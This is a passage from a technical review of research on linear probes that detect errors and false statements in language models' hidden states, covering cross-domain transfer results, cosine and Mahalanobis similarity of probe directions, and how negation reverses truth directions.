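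For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 in-domain, 0.71 on a different task of the same type, and 0.65 on a task of a different type. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.80, 0.67 and 0.62. Switching to another task of the same type lowered AUROC by about 0.13, and changing the type of reasoning as well lowered it by only another 0.05 or 0.06. Even this small difference may overstate the effect of reasoning type, because 12 of the 92 same-type pairs are the same puzzle with a different number of objects, and these probably transfer unusually well. Arithmetic was again the outlier. In Llama, transfer between arithmetic and the other types averaged 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 among the other five.

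### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer between professional domains, using individual neurons instead of whole hidden states. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed vector by that number before adding the result to the hidden state. The researchers scored neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ by

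$$c_j^{(\ell)}=a_j^{(\ell)}\,\bigl\|w_j^{(\ell)}\bigr\|_2$$

Here $a_j^{(\ell)}$ is the activation and $\|w_j^{(\ell)}\|_2$ is the length of the neuron's fixed vector, so a high score means that the neuron adds a lot to the hidden state. They then trained a logistic regression on all the neurons' scores to predict wrong answers, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, are the "hallucination neurons".

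The researchers did this separately for six domains in five models with three to eight billion parameters, starting with 1,000 questions per domain. The table shows the average AUROC across the five models, with the permitted answer format in brackets.

| Trained on | General knowledge | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (free text) | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
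| Law (five options) | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average score was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer was strongest between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. In Mistral-7B, classifiers trained on law scored 0.873 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.845 on law, close to the in-domain results. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains require structured logical reasoning.

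A simpler explanation is that law and science are the only two multiple-choice datasets of the six. Language models often favour certain positions in a list of options, and they tend to be wrong more often when they choose an option because of its position. A classifier could learn to detect this on legal questions and then detect it on science questions, even if the two tasks share no reasoning. The matrix can't distinguish these explanations, because no other pair shares the multiple-choice format. Asking the legal and science questions again with free-text answers would test this directly.

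Some results were far below 0.5. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take this to mean that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But the classifier scored only 0.563 on code itself, so it had hardly learned to detect errors even there. Both tasks allow just two answers, and the classifier may have tracked which one the model gave. If the model answers yes too often in one task and no too often in the other, such a classifier would rank the answers backwards. The test sets for moral judgements were also small, with 66 examples for Nemotron-4B and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B.

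The matrix is good evidence that these classifiers transfer badly, but weaker evidence that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both, so different neurons can serve equally well within one domain. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

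### Code

Programming makes it easier to separate some of these factors, because the same problem can come with different instructions. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained boosted decision trees on the hidden states of four recent open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The two benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which requires the use of software libraries. For each transfer, Klassert reports the best result from several choices of token, so the scores are a little optimistic.

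Changing the topic had little effect. BigCodeBench covers seven areas, such as networking, cryptography and visualisation. Klassert removed each area from the training data in turn and tested the probe on the area left out. The average change in AUROC across the seven areas ranged from −0.020 to +0.022, depending on the model. The in-domain scores were only 0.64 to 0.73, so they had limited room to fall before reaching chance (0.5), but a large topic effect should still have been visible.

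Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. Probes trained on BigCodeBench with its short instructions averaged 0.77 on LiveCodeBench, where in-domain probes averaged 0.88. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench averaged 0.61 on BigCodeBench, where in-domain probes averaged 0.68.

Klassert notes that probes trained on the harder benchmark, BigCodeBench, do well on the easier one, LiveCodeBench. Scores are higher in that direction, but mainly because right and wrong answers are easier to separate on LiveCodeBench. Transfer from hard to easy lost more (0.11) than transfer from easy to hard (0.07), but it kept a slightly larger share of the in-domain advantage over guessing (71% compared with 63%). These results don't give a clear reason to prefer hard training problems.

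The prompt format also affected transfer. A second version of BigCodeBench presents the same problems in a format closer to LiveCodeBench's. Probes trained on this version averaged 0.80 on LiveCodeBench, up from 0.77, with gains for three of the four models, the largest being 0.07. Because the problems are the same, a difference in required skill can't explain the improvement, although the models write different programs in response to the two prompts.

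### Skill, topic, format or difficulty

The next table compares the main results. The in-domain column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on the target dataset, except for the work of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, where it gives the TriviaQA probe's score on TriviaQA. Ranges cover different models, and the in-domain range for *The Confidence Manifold* also covers its three target datasets.

| Study | Source | Target | In-domain | Transfer |
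|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | Cities | 0.73–0.83 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | Simple sums | 0.73–0.83 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.60 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | SciQ, CommonsenseQA, FEVER | 0.61–0.96 | 0.39–0.66 |
| Zhang and colleagues (8B model) | GSM8K | MATH | 0.84 | 0.80 |
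| Zhang and colleagues (8B model) | KnowLogic | MATH | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues (8B model) | GSM8K | KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | A reasoning task | Another of the same type | 0.80–0.84 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | A reasoning task | One of a different type | 0.80–0.84 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Science | Law | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | One domain | Any other domain | 0.78 | 0.56 |
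| Klassert | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Klassert | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Whether two tasks require the same skill is the best single predictor of transfer here, but not a very good one. It correctly predicts transfer among general-knowledge datasets and between GSM8K and MATH in most models. It doesn't predict that trivia probes succeed on simple sums, that logic probes succeed on mathematics, or that TruthfulQA probes fail on other factual questions. In the 25-task comparison, which averages over the most pairs, the type of reasoning accounts for less than a third of the total loss.

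Topic seems to matter less, judging by the results for the coding areas and the success of trivia probes on cities and birth years. BioASQ is the main counterexample, but it differs from the general-knowledge datasets in more than topic.

Format has a measurable effect in the coding experiment and may explain the link between law and science. It can't explain every result, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only open-ended questions and still found a sharp failure on GSM8K. A shared format doesn't guarantee transfer either. The moral and code datasets both have two possible answers, but a classifier trained on either one was nearly useless on the other, though code was hard to predict even in-domain.

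A difference in difficulty does little harm to transfer when the skill stays the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports transfer in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. It measures selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions the system doesn't decline. The GSM8K probe nearly matched the in-domain result on OlympiadBench, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss from GSM8K to AIME, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.80 in-domain, but their AIME test had only 30 problems.

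A probe can score well just by detecting hard questions, so a wide range of difficulty in the target task may predict a high transfer score better than any similarity between the two tasks. This would explain why trivia probes do so well on tasks involving cities and simple sums. Researchers could test this by matching questions on the model's usual success rate and checking whether the probe still separates right from wrong answers.

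None of these experiments varies skill, topic, format and difficulty independently. An experiment could do this by asking the same factual questions in free text and as multiple choice, doing the same with reasoning problems, and including easy and hard questions in every group. Comparing the drops in detector performance between groups would then show how much each change hurts transfer. The closest existing designs keep the same questions and change one other thing, as Klassert did with the prompt.

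*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) similarly tested transfer between languages. It used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, training a detector in one language and testing it in the other. Performance fell in all six models, by amounts that varied considerably with the model and the direction of transfer. The detector used summary measures of the model's internal activity and token probabilities instead of raw hidden states, so an ordinary probe might behave differently. The models also wrote new answers in each language and presumably made different mistakes, so even this design changes more than the language.

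Transfer can depend as much on the model as on the choice of tasks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports transfer results among three datasets for small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The Llama probe was 18.9 percentage points more accurate in-domain than always guessing the more common outcome, and 15.2 points more accurate on the other datasets. On new datasets, the Gemma and Qwen probes were less accurate on average than this baseline. Accuracy depends on the cutoff used to classify answers, so the probes' ranking of answers may have transferred better than these figures suggest.

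There is some evidence that detectors transfer better in larger models. Of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had good transfer between the most datasets, despite its failure on GSM8K. Vaddi and Vaddi found no consistent trend between three and eight billion parameters, but that range is narrow, and a single 70-billion-parameter model isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of training.

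## Comparing the directions that detectors learn

Transfer tests show how well a probe works on a new dataset but not why it fails, so several researchers have looked for the reason in the probes' weights. A probe trained on TriviaQA and a probe trained on GSM8K each have one weight for every number in the hidden state, so the two are easy to compare. Very different weights may mean that the model represents correctness differently in the two tasks, but weights can also differ for other reasons. The usual measure of similarity can make two probes look unrelated, or even opposed, when they rank answers in almost the same order.

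### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two probe directions. For directions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ it is

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A^\top\theta_B}{\|\theta_A\|\,\|\theta_B\|}$$

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying each weight in one probe by the matching weight in the other and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of the two directions' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

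Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of a probe's weight vector, which is reasonable because doubling all the weights doesn't change how the probe ranks answers. Two probes with a cosine of 1 therefore have the same AUROC on every dataset. But probes with a low cosine can still rank the answers in a particular dataset in much the same order.

Interpreting a cosine also requires a baseline, which is the value two random directions would give. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average absolute cosine of around 0.013 for about 4,000 dimensions. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore low, but still about nine times the average for random directions.

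### Weights, supports and clusters across seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues calculated the cosine between every pair of probes in their seven-dataset experiment. Most were below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, well short of perpendicular. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, and these transferred well to each other's datasets. Across all pairs, a higher cosine tended to go with a smaller loss of AUROC relative to the in-domain probe. The correlation was 0.59, so cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation in the loss.

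A correlation can't establish that the geometry is what Azizian and colleagues call "the cause for the performance drops". TriviaQA and Natural Questions have similar topics and formats, and either similarity could produce both similar weights and good transfer. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't explain asymmetric transfer, such as that between TriviaQA and Math in the ten-dataset experiment.

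The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.000038 suggests. A correlation of 0.59 has roughly this p-value if all 42 source-target pairs from the seven datasets are independent. They are not independent, because they contain only 21 different cosines and each dataset appears in 12 of the pairs.

Azizian and colleagues also compared sparse probes. They replaced the penalty on squared weights with a penalty on absolute values, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. This didn't reduce the AUROC. They then compared the probes' supports, meaning which of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state each probe still used. Most pairs shared less than 15% of their supports, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes shared more than 30%.

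As with Vaddi and Vaddi's hallucination neurons, low overlap between the numbers two probes use is weak evidence that the probes detect separate signals. Lee and colleagues trained sparse probes on five versions of the same training data, any two of which shared most of their examples. Only four of the 20 most heavily weighted numbers were the same in all five. Probes using 100 randomly chosen numbers from the hidden state reached an average AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.950 for probes using the whole hidden state. Two probes can therefore use entirely different numbers and still detect much the same thing. To interpret an overlap of 15% between probes trained on different datasets, we would need to know the overlap between probes trained on separate halves of one dataset.

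Azizian and colleagues also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The hidden states clustered by dataset. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA overlapped slightly, while the biology and maths datasets were clearly separate. Right and wrong answers were much less visibly separated than the datasets were, which the researchers take to confirm that the correctness signal depends on the task.

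However, hidden states can cluster by dataset and still share a signal of correctness. Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 2 for wrong trivia answers and 3 for correct ones, and 102 for wrong maths answers and 103 for correct ones. A plot would show two distant clusters, but a positive weight on that number would help to rank correct answers above wrong ones in both datasets, though each would need its own threshold.

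The clusters may also have little to do with how the model solves each task. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning, with 250 questions per type and a different benchmark for each type. The probes were 100% accurate, but they could have been recognising each benchmark from its wording or layout. When the researchers used regression to remove the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the hidden states, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, about what guessing would give (33.3%).

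Sahoo and colleagues' experiment shows that separating datasets perfectly isn't evidence of separate ways of reasoning, let alone separate correctness signals. But their conclusion that format explains all of the separation is too strong. Each type of reasoning corresponded to one benchmark, so removing the differences between benchmarks necessarily removed any differences between types of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may have removed genuine signal too.

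### Artefact or type of error

Some researchers compare average hidden states instead of trained weights. Lee and colleagues gave three models of seven or eight billion parameters a question or conversation followed by a ready-made response, which was either factual or hallucinated. The *mean shift* is the difference between the two average hidden states:

$$\delta=\mu_{\text{hallucinated}}-\mu_{\text{factual}}$$

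Scoring responses along the direction of the mean shift alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834 on three datasets. Logistic regression reached 0.952, partly because it can give less weight to directions in which responses vary for reasons unrelated to truth. When the researchers removed the mean shift from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499, and they concluded that the mean shift dominates the signal. But this drop would be expected, because a linear probe finds a direction in which the two groups have different averages, and removing the mean shift makes the averages equal in every direction. The 0.834 is a better measure of how well the mean shift separates the groups by itself.

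Lee and colleagues then compared the mean shifts from TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, a dataset of informative conversations. The average absolute cosine between shifts from different datasets was 0.116. They suggested that the datasets may contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction, or that the differences may be artefacts of how each dataset was put together, such as its formatting or its rules for labelling responses.

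To find out why the mean shifts differ between datasets, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with no shared question categories and calculated a mean shift for each. The average cosine between the halves was 0.849, about seven times the cosine between datasets. They take this as evidence that the type of hallucination is the main reason.

The split doesn't support that conclusion, because both explanations predict a high cosine within TruthfulQA. The two halves contain the same type of error, since the whole dataset is about misconceptions, but they also share a format, a labelling convention and a way of writing false answers. If the false answers had a recognisable style, it would contribute to the mean shift in both halves and raise the cosine between them. The split does show that the mean shift is fairly stable across topics, and that random error in estimating it is probably not why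 the cosines between datasets are so low.

Subtracting one average from the other cancels out artefacts that affect true and false responses equally, such as a fixed line at the start of every prompt. Response length doesn't cancel out, but Lee and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, and controlling for it changed the probes' results by at most 0.003. Other differences between true and false responses could remain, and the format might also change how the model represents an error.

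In the same paper, the mean shifts for HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial had the lowest cosine similarity of the three dataset pairs in every model, between 0.075 and 0.098. This counts against the explanation by type of error, because both datasets consist of conversational replies, so their errors should resemble each other more than they resemble TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

The other result comes from a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept the dataset the same and changed only the source of the answers. On TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the mean shift from those answers to 817 answers that the model had generated itself, the AUROC was 0.477. The cosine between the mean shifts for ready-made and generated answers was −0.095. So changing the source of the answers can produce directions as close to perpendicular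 as changing the dataset does. The pilot doesn't settle the question, because the model's own mistakes may also differ in type from the ready-made ones, but it suggests that geometry measured on ready-made answers may not apply to error detectors.

A more decisive experiment would vary the type of error and the format separately. Researchers could write two types of error, common misconceptions and claims that a supplied document doesn't support, both as short answers and as replies in a conversation. The same people would write the true and false versions so that style didn't distinguish them. If the type of error determines the direction, misconceptions should have similar mean shifts in both formats. If format determines it, the two types of error should have similar mean shifts within each format.

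### Directions in which the data hardly vary

Ying and colleagues object to ordinary cosine because it counts every dimension of the hidden state equally, although the data vary much more in some directions than in others. In their experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, the hidden state has 8,192 dimensions, but they estimate that the data effectively occupy fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the remaining directions have almost no effect on how it ranks answers. Yet these weights can differ greatly between probes, and they can dominate the cosine because there are thousands of such directions.

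Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the target data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A^\top\Sigma\,\theta_B}{\sqrt{\theta_A^\top\Sigma\,\theta_A}\,\sqrt{\theta_B^\top\Sigma\,\theta_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target dataset's hidden states, which describes how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. The formula gives the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It uses $\Sigma$ rather than the inverse found in the Mahalanobis distance because it compares probe weights instead of data points, and weights matter most in directions where the data vary most. The inverse would give those directions less weight.

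A small example shows how far the two measures can disagree. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1\times1+3\times(-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=\frac{-8}{10}=-0.8$$

This makes the probes look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis value is

$$\frac{100\times1\times1+1\times3\times(-3)}{\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{109}}=\frac{91}{109}\approx0.83$$

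The probes weight the second number differently, but that number hardly varies, so they would rank most pairs of answers in the same order. For example, if one answer has the hidden state (10, 1) and another has (−5, −1), probe A scores them 13 and −8 and probe B scores them 7 and −2, so both rank the first answer higher.

The ordinary cosine also depends on the units. If we divided the first number by 10, its variance would be 1, and the probes would need weights of (10, 3) and (10, −3) to produce the same scores. Their ordinary cosine would change from −0.8 to 0.83.

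In Ying and colleagues' experiments on truth and lying, the Mahalanobis cosine between the source probe and a probe trained on the target accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC. Ordinary cosine accounted for 56%, and was close to zero for most pairs of datasets whether or not the probes transferred. For example, it was near zero between the probes for definitional truths (such as how many sides a triangle has) and empirical facts, even though the probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

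In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) repeated the comparison with other models and kinds of data. They trained the target probe on half of the target data and measured AUROC on the other half. The table gives $R^2$ for predicting transfer AUROC.

| Model | Data | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Truth and lying | 0.980 | 0.441 |
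| Llama-3.3-70B | Gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truth and lying | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Truth and lying | 0.994 | 0.656 |

Researchers often rescale each number in the hidden state to have the same variance before training a probe, but this isn't enough to fix ordinary cosine. When the follow-up accounted for each number's variance but not for how the numbers vary together, $R^2$ was 0.438 for truth and lying in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.002 for the general language tasks.

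The follow-up also explains why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between the source probe's average scores for true and false statements in the target data, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow a normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

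where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula holds when the target probe separates its own training data very well. If $s$ is 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0. For $s$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, the AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83. Both curves flatten at a similar rate, so the AUROC stays close to 0.5 plus 0.58 times the Mahalanobis cosine over this range.

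This derivation makes the 98% less surprising. The expression $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the true-or-false labels. When the target probe separates its training data almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of those labels. Comparing the two probes is then close to testing the source probe on labelled target data, which is also how the AUROC is obtained. The result is good evidence that ordinary cosine is a poor measure, but it doesn't independently explain why some probes transfer and others don't. The comparison also doesn't save any labelling, because anyone with enough labelled target data to train the target probe could test the source probe on that data instead.

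The prediction also depends on the target probe being close to the best possible one. In the two-number example, if correctness depended only on the second number, probe A would rank correct answers slightly above wrong ones and probe B slightly below, despite their Mahalanobis cosine of 0.83. Neither would be a good probe for that dataset, because the first number, which is unrelated to correctness, dominates both.

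When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used differences between averages as the probe directions, $R^2$ fell to 0.79. Lee and colleagues use directions of this kind, as do Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Very unequal numbers of true and false examples also weakened the relationship in simulations, and the data for error detectors often contain unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. Neither of the two papers on the Mahalanobis cosine tests it on probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct, so its accuracy for those probes is unknown.

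### What near-orthogonal weights prove

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make the most recent claim that correctness directions are orthogonal. They computed a direction for each dataset by averaging, over up to 50 questions, the difference between the hidden state for the correct answer and those for the wrong options. They used ARC-Challenge (school science questions), biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and TruthfulQA, and tested five models with one to eight billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and in three of the models every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value. They conclude that models represent different notions of correctness in independent subspaces.

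Their own transfer results don't fit this well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the three models with the lowest cosines, a low cosine went with excellent transfer to one dataset and poor transfer to another. On the MMLU biology questions, choosing answers with the ARC direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities, while the direction calculated from MMLU biology itself gave no improvement. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction gained only 4.8 points, compared with 41.5 for TruthfulQA's own direction.

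Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure of the MMLU direction to its small calibration set, which had only 10 to 30 questions per subject. The small set could also explain the direction's low cosine with the ARC direction, because random error in the estimates lowers their cosine. Suppose two datasets have the same true direction, with length 1, but each estimate of it also contains random error of length 2. In a high-dimensional space, the two errors will be almost perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. The dot product of the estimates is then about 1 and the product of their lengths is about 5, so their cosine is only about 0.2.

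The same calculation applies if the extra part is a real signal that works only on one dataset. If two probes each combine a shared signal of length 1 with a dataset-specific signal of length 2, their cosine is again 0.2. Logistic regression weights depend on both the mean shift and how the hidden states vary within each dataset, so two datasets with the same mean shift can produce different weights.

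When the estimates are reliable, near-orthogonal weights rule out the hypothesis that true and false responses differ in the same way in every dataset. If they did, the mean shifts that Lee and colleagues calculated from thousands of examples would have cosines close to 1, as they nearly did within TruthfulQA. A probe trained on one dataset therefore shouldn't be treated as a general measure of correctness. But the datasets could still share a signal, because a shared signal mixed with larger dataset-specific ones would also produce a low cosine.

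Directions can be perpendicular without being specific to different tasks. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false with high accuracy in every domain they tested.

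## Controlled tests of negation, difficulty and prompt wording

Benchmarks such as TriviaQA and GSM8K differ in topic, wording, difficulty and required skill, so when a probe fails to transfer between them, it is hard to tell why. Some researchers therefore write their own sentences and change one thing at a time. They insert the word "not", add a step of reasoning, or put a question in front of the statement. Nearly all of these experiments test whether probes can detect the truth of a statement, not the correctness of the model's own answers. They are more useful for explaining why a probe fails than for estimating how often an error detector would fail.

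### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters). As before, the probes did fairly well on topics missing from their training data. The researchers then negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three late layers.

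| Topic | Plain sentences | Negated sentences, no negations in training | Negated sentences, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing gives 50%. Probes trained without negated sentences did worse than guessing in five of the six combinations of topic and layer. If a probe ignored "not" completely, it would be right only on negated sentences whose plain versions it got wrong, and its accuracy on scientific facts would be about 18%. The actual results lie between that and guessing, so the probes' outputs on negated sentences were partly reversed.

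For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated sentences about the other topic. Accuracy rose only a little. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

One such feature is how closely the parts of a sentence are associated. "Earth" and "sun" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured a similar feature, the log-probability of a sentence under Llama 2 70B. For plain sentences that place a city in a country, the correlation between log-probability and truth was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because France is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. For sentences that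 translate Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 for plain sentences and −0.89 for negated ones.

Probes can detect more than probability, however. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on the plain Spanish translations, but worse than chance where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, which differ from the comparisons in both topic and sentence structure.

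Including opposites in the training data helped. Adding negated city sentences to the plain ones improved accuracy mainly on other negated sentences, but adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" ones also improved transfer to datasets unlike either. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the hidden state contains one feature that always correlates with truth and another whose correlation with truth changes sign. Training on opposites would then stop the probe from using the second.

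### How one direction reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave this explanation a more exact form. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the hidden states. One direction in it, $t_G$, separates true from false in general. The other, $t_P$, separates them one way for affirmed statements and the opposite way for negated ones. In simplified form, the average hidden state is

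$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one, and $\mu$ is an average that all the statements share.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $\mu$ is zero, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2). If we train a probe on affirmed statements by subtracting the average false hidden state from the average true one, we get (2, 4), which ranks statements in the same order as (1, 2). The last column shows its scores.

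| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on affirmed statements and 0 on negated ones. However, the first number in each hidden state is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so it separates true from false across all four statements. A probe trained on all four would use the first number, because the second averages zero among both the true and the false statements.

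The second number is 2 whenever the sentence names Paris and France and −2 whenever it names Paris and Japan, so it tracks whether the city and country match. That is not quite the same as detecting the word "not", although researchers often call $t_P$ the polarity direction. A model plausibly has to work out whether the two names match before it can account for the negation.

Whether the probe reverses depends on the relative size of the two directions. If they are perpendicular, the probe trained on affirmed statements gives a true negated statement a score proportional to

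$$\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2$$

and a false one the same score with the opposite sign. The probe transfers if $t_G$ is longer, reverses if $t_P$ is longer, and is no better than chance if they are equally long. All three outcomes are possible with exactly the same general signal present.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a nearly complete reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction calculated from affirmed statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmed statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction, made by adding the true-minus-false differences for the two kinds of statement, reached 0.954 on negated statements. The general direction was tested on new facts, but its training data included negations, so the result is evidence that a common direction exists, not that a probe can find one from affirmed statements alone.

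Vicidomini also found the direction along which the differences between true and false statements varied most, without using negation labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with the general direction. In this small model, the signal that changes sign under negation was therefore more prominent than the general one.

Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a classifier. In a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger reports that it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios. Logistic regression reached 79% on those scenarios. This is impressive transfer from short training sentences, but the scenarios tested lies rather than mistakes. Bürger also acknowledges that the general direction might be a combination of other features, which might not occur together in kinds of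 text that nobody has tested.

### The layer matters

All of these reversals could depend on which layer the probe reads. In Llama 2 13B, Marks and Tegmark compared the direction that separates true from false city statements with the direction that does so for their negations. The two directions were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and roughly the same in later layers.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) assembled nine sets of true and false statements, three of them from Marks and Tegmark, and trained a linear probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with about two to nine billion parameters. The factual tasks all use the locations of cities, so harder tasks require more steps but not more obscure knowledge.

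| Task | What the model has to check | Example (some wording simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
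| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

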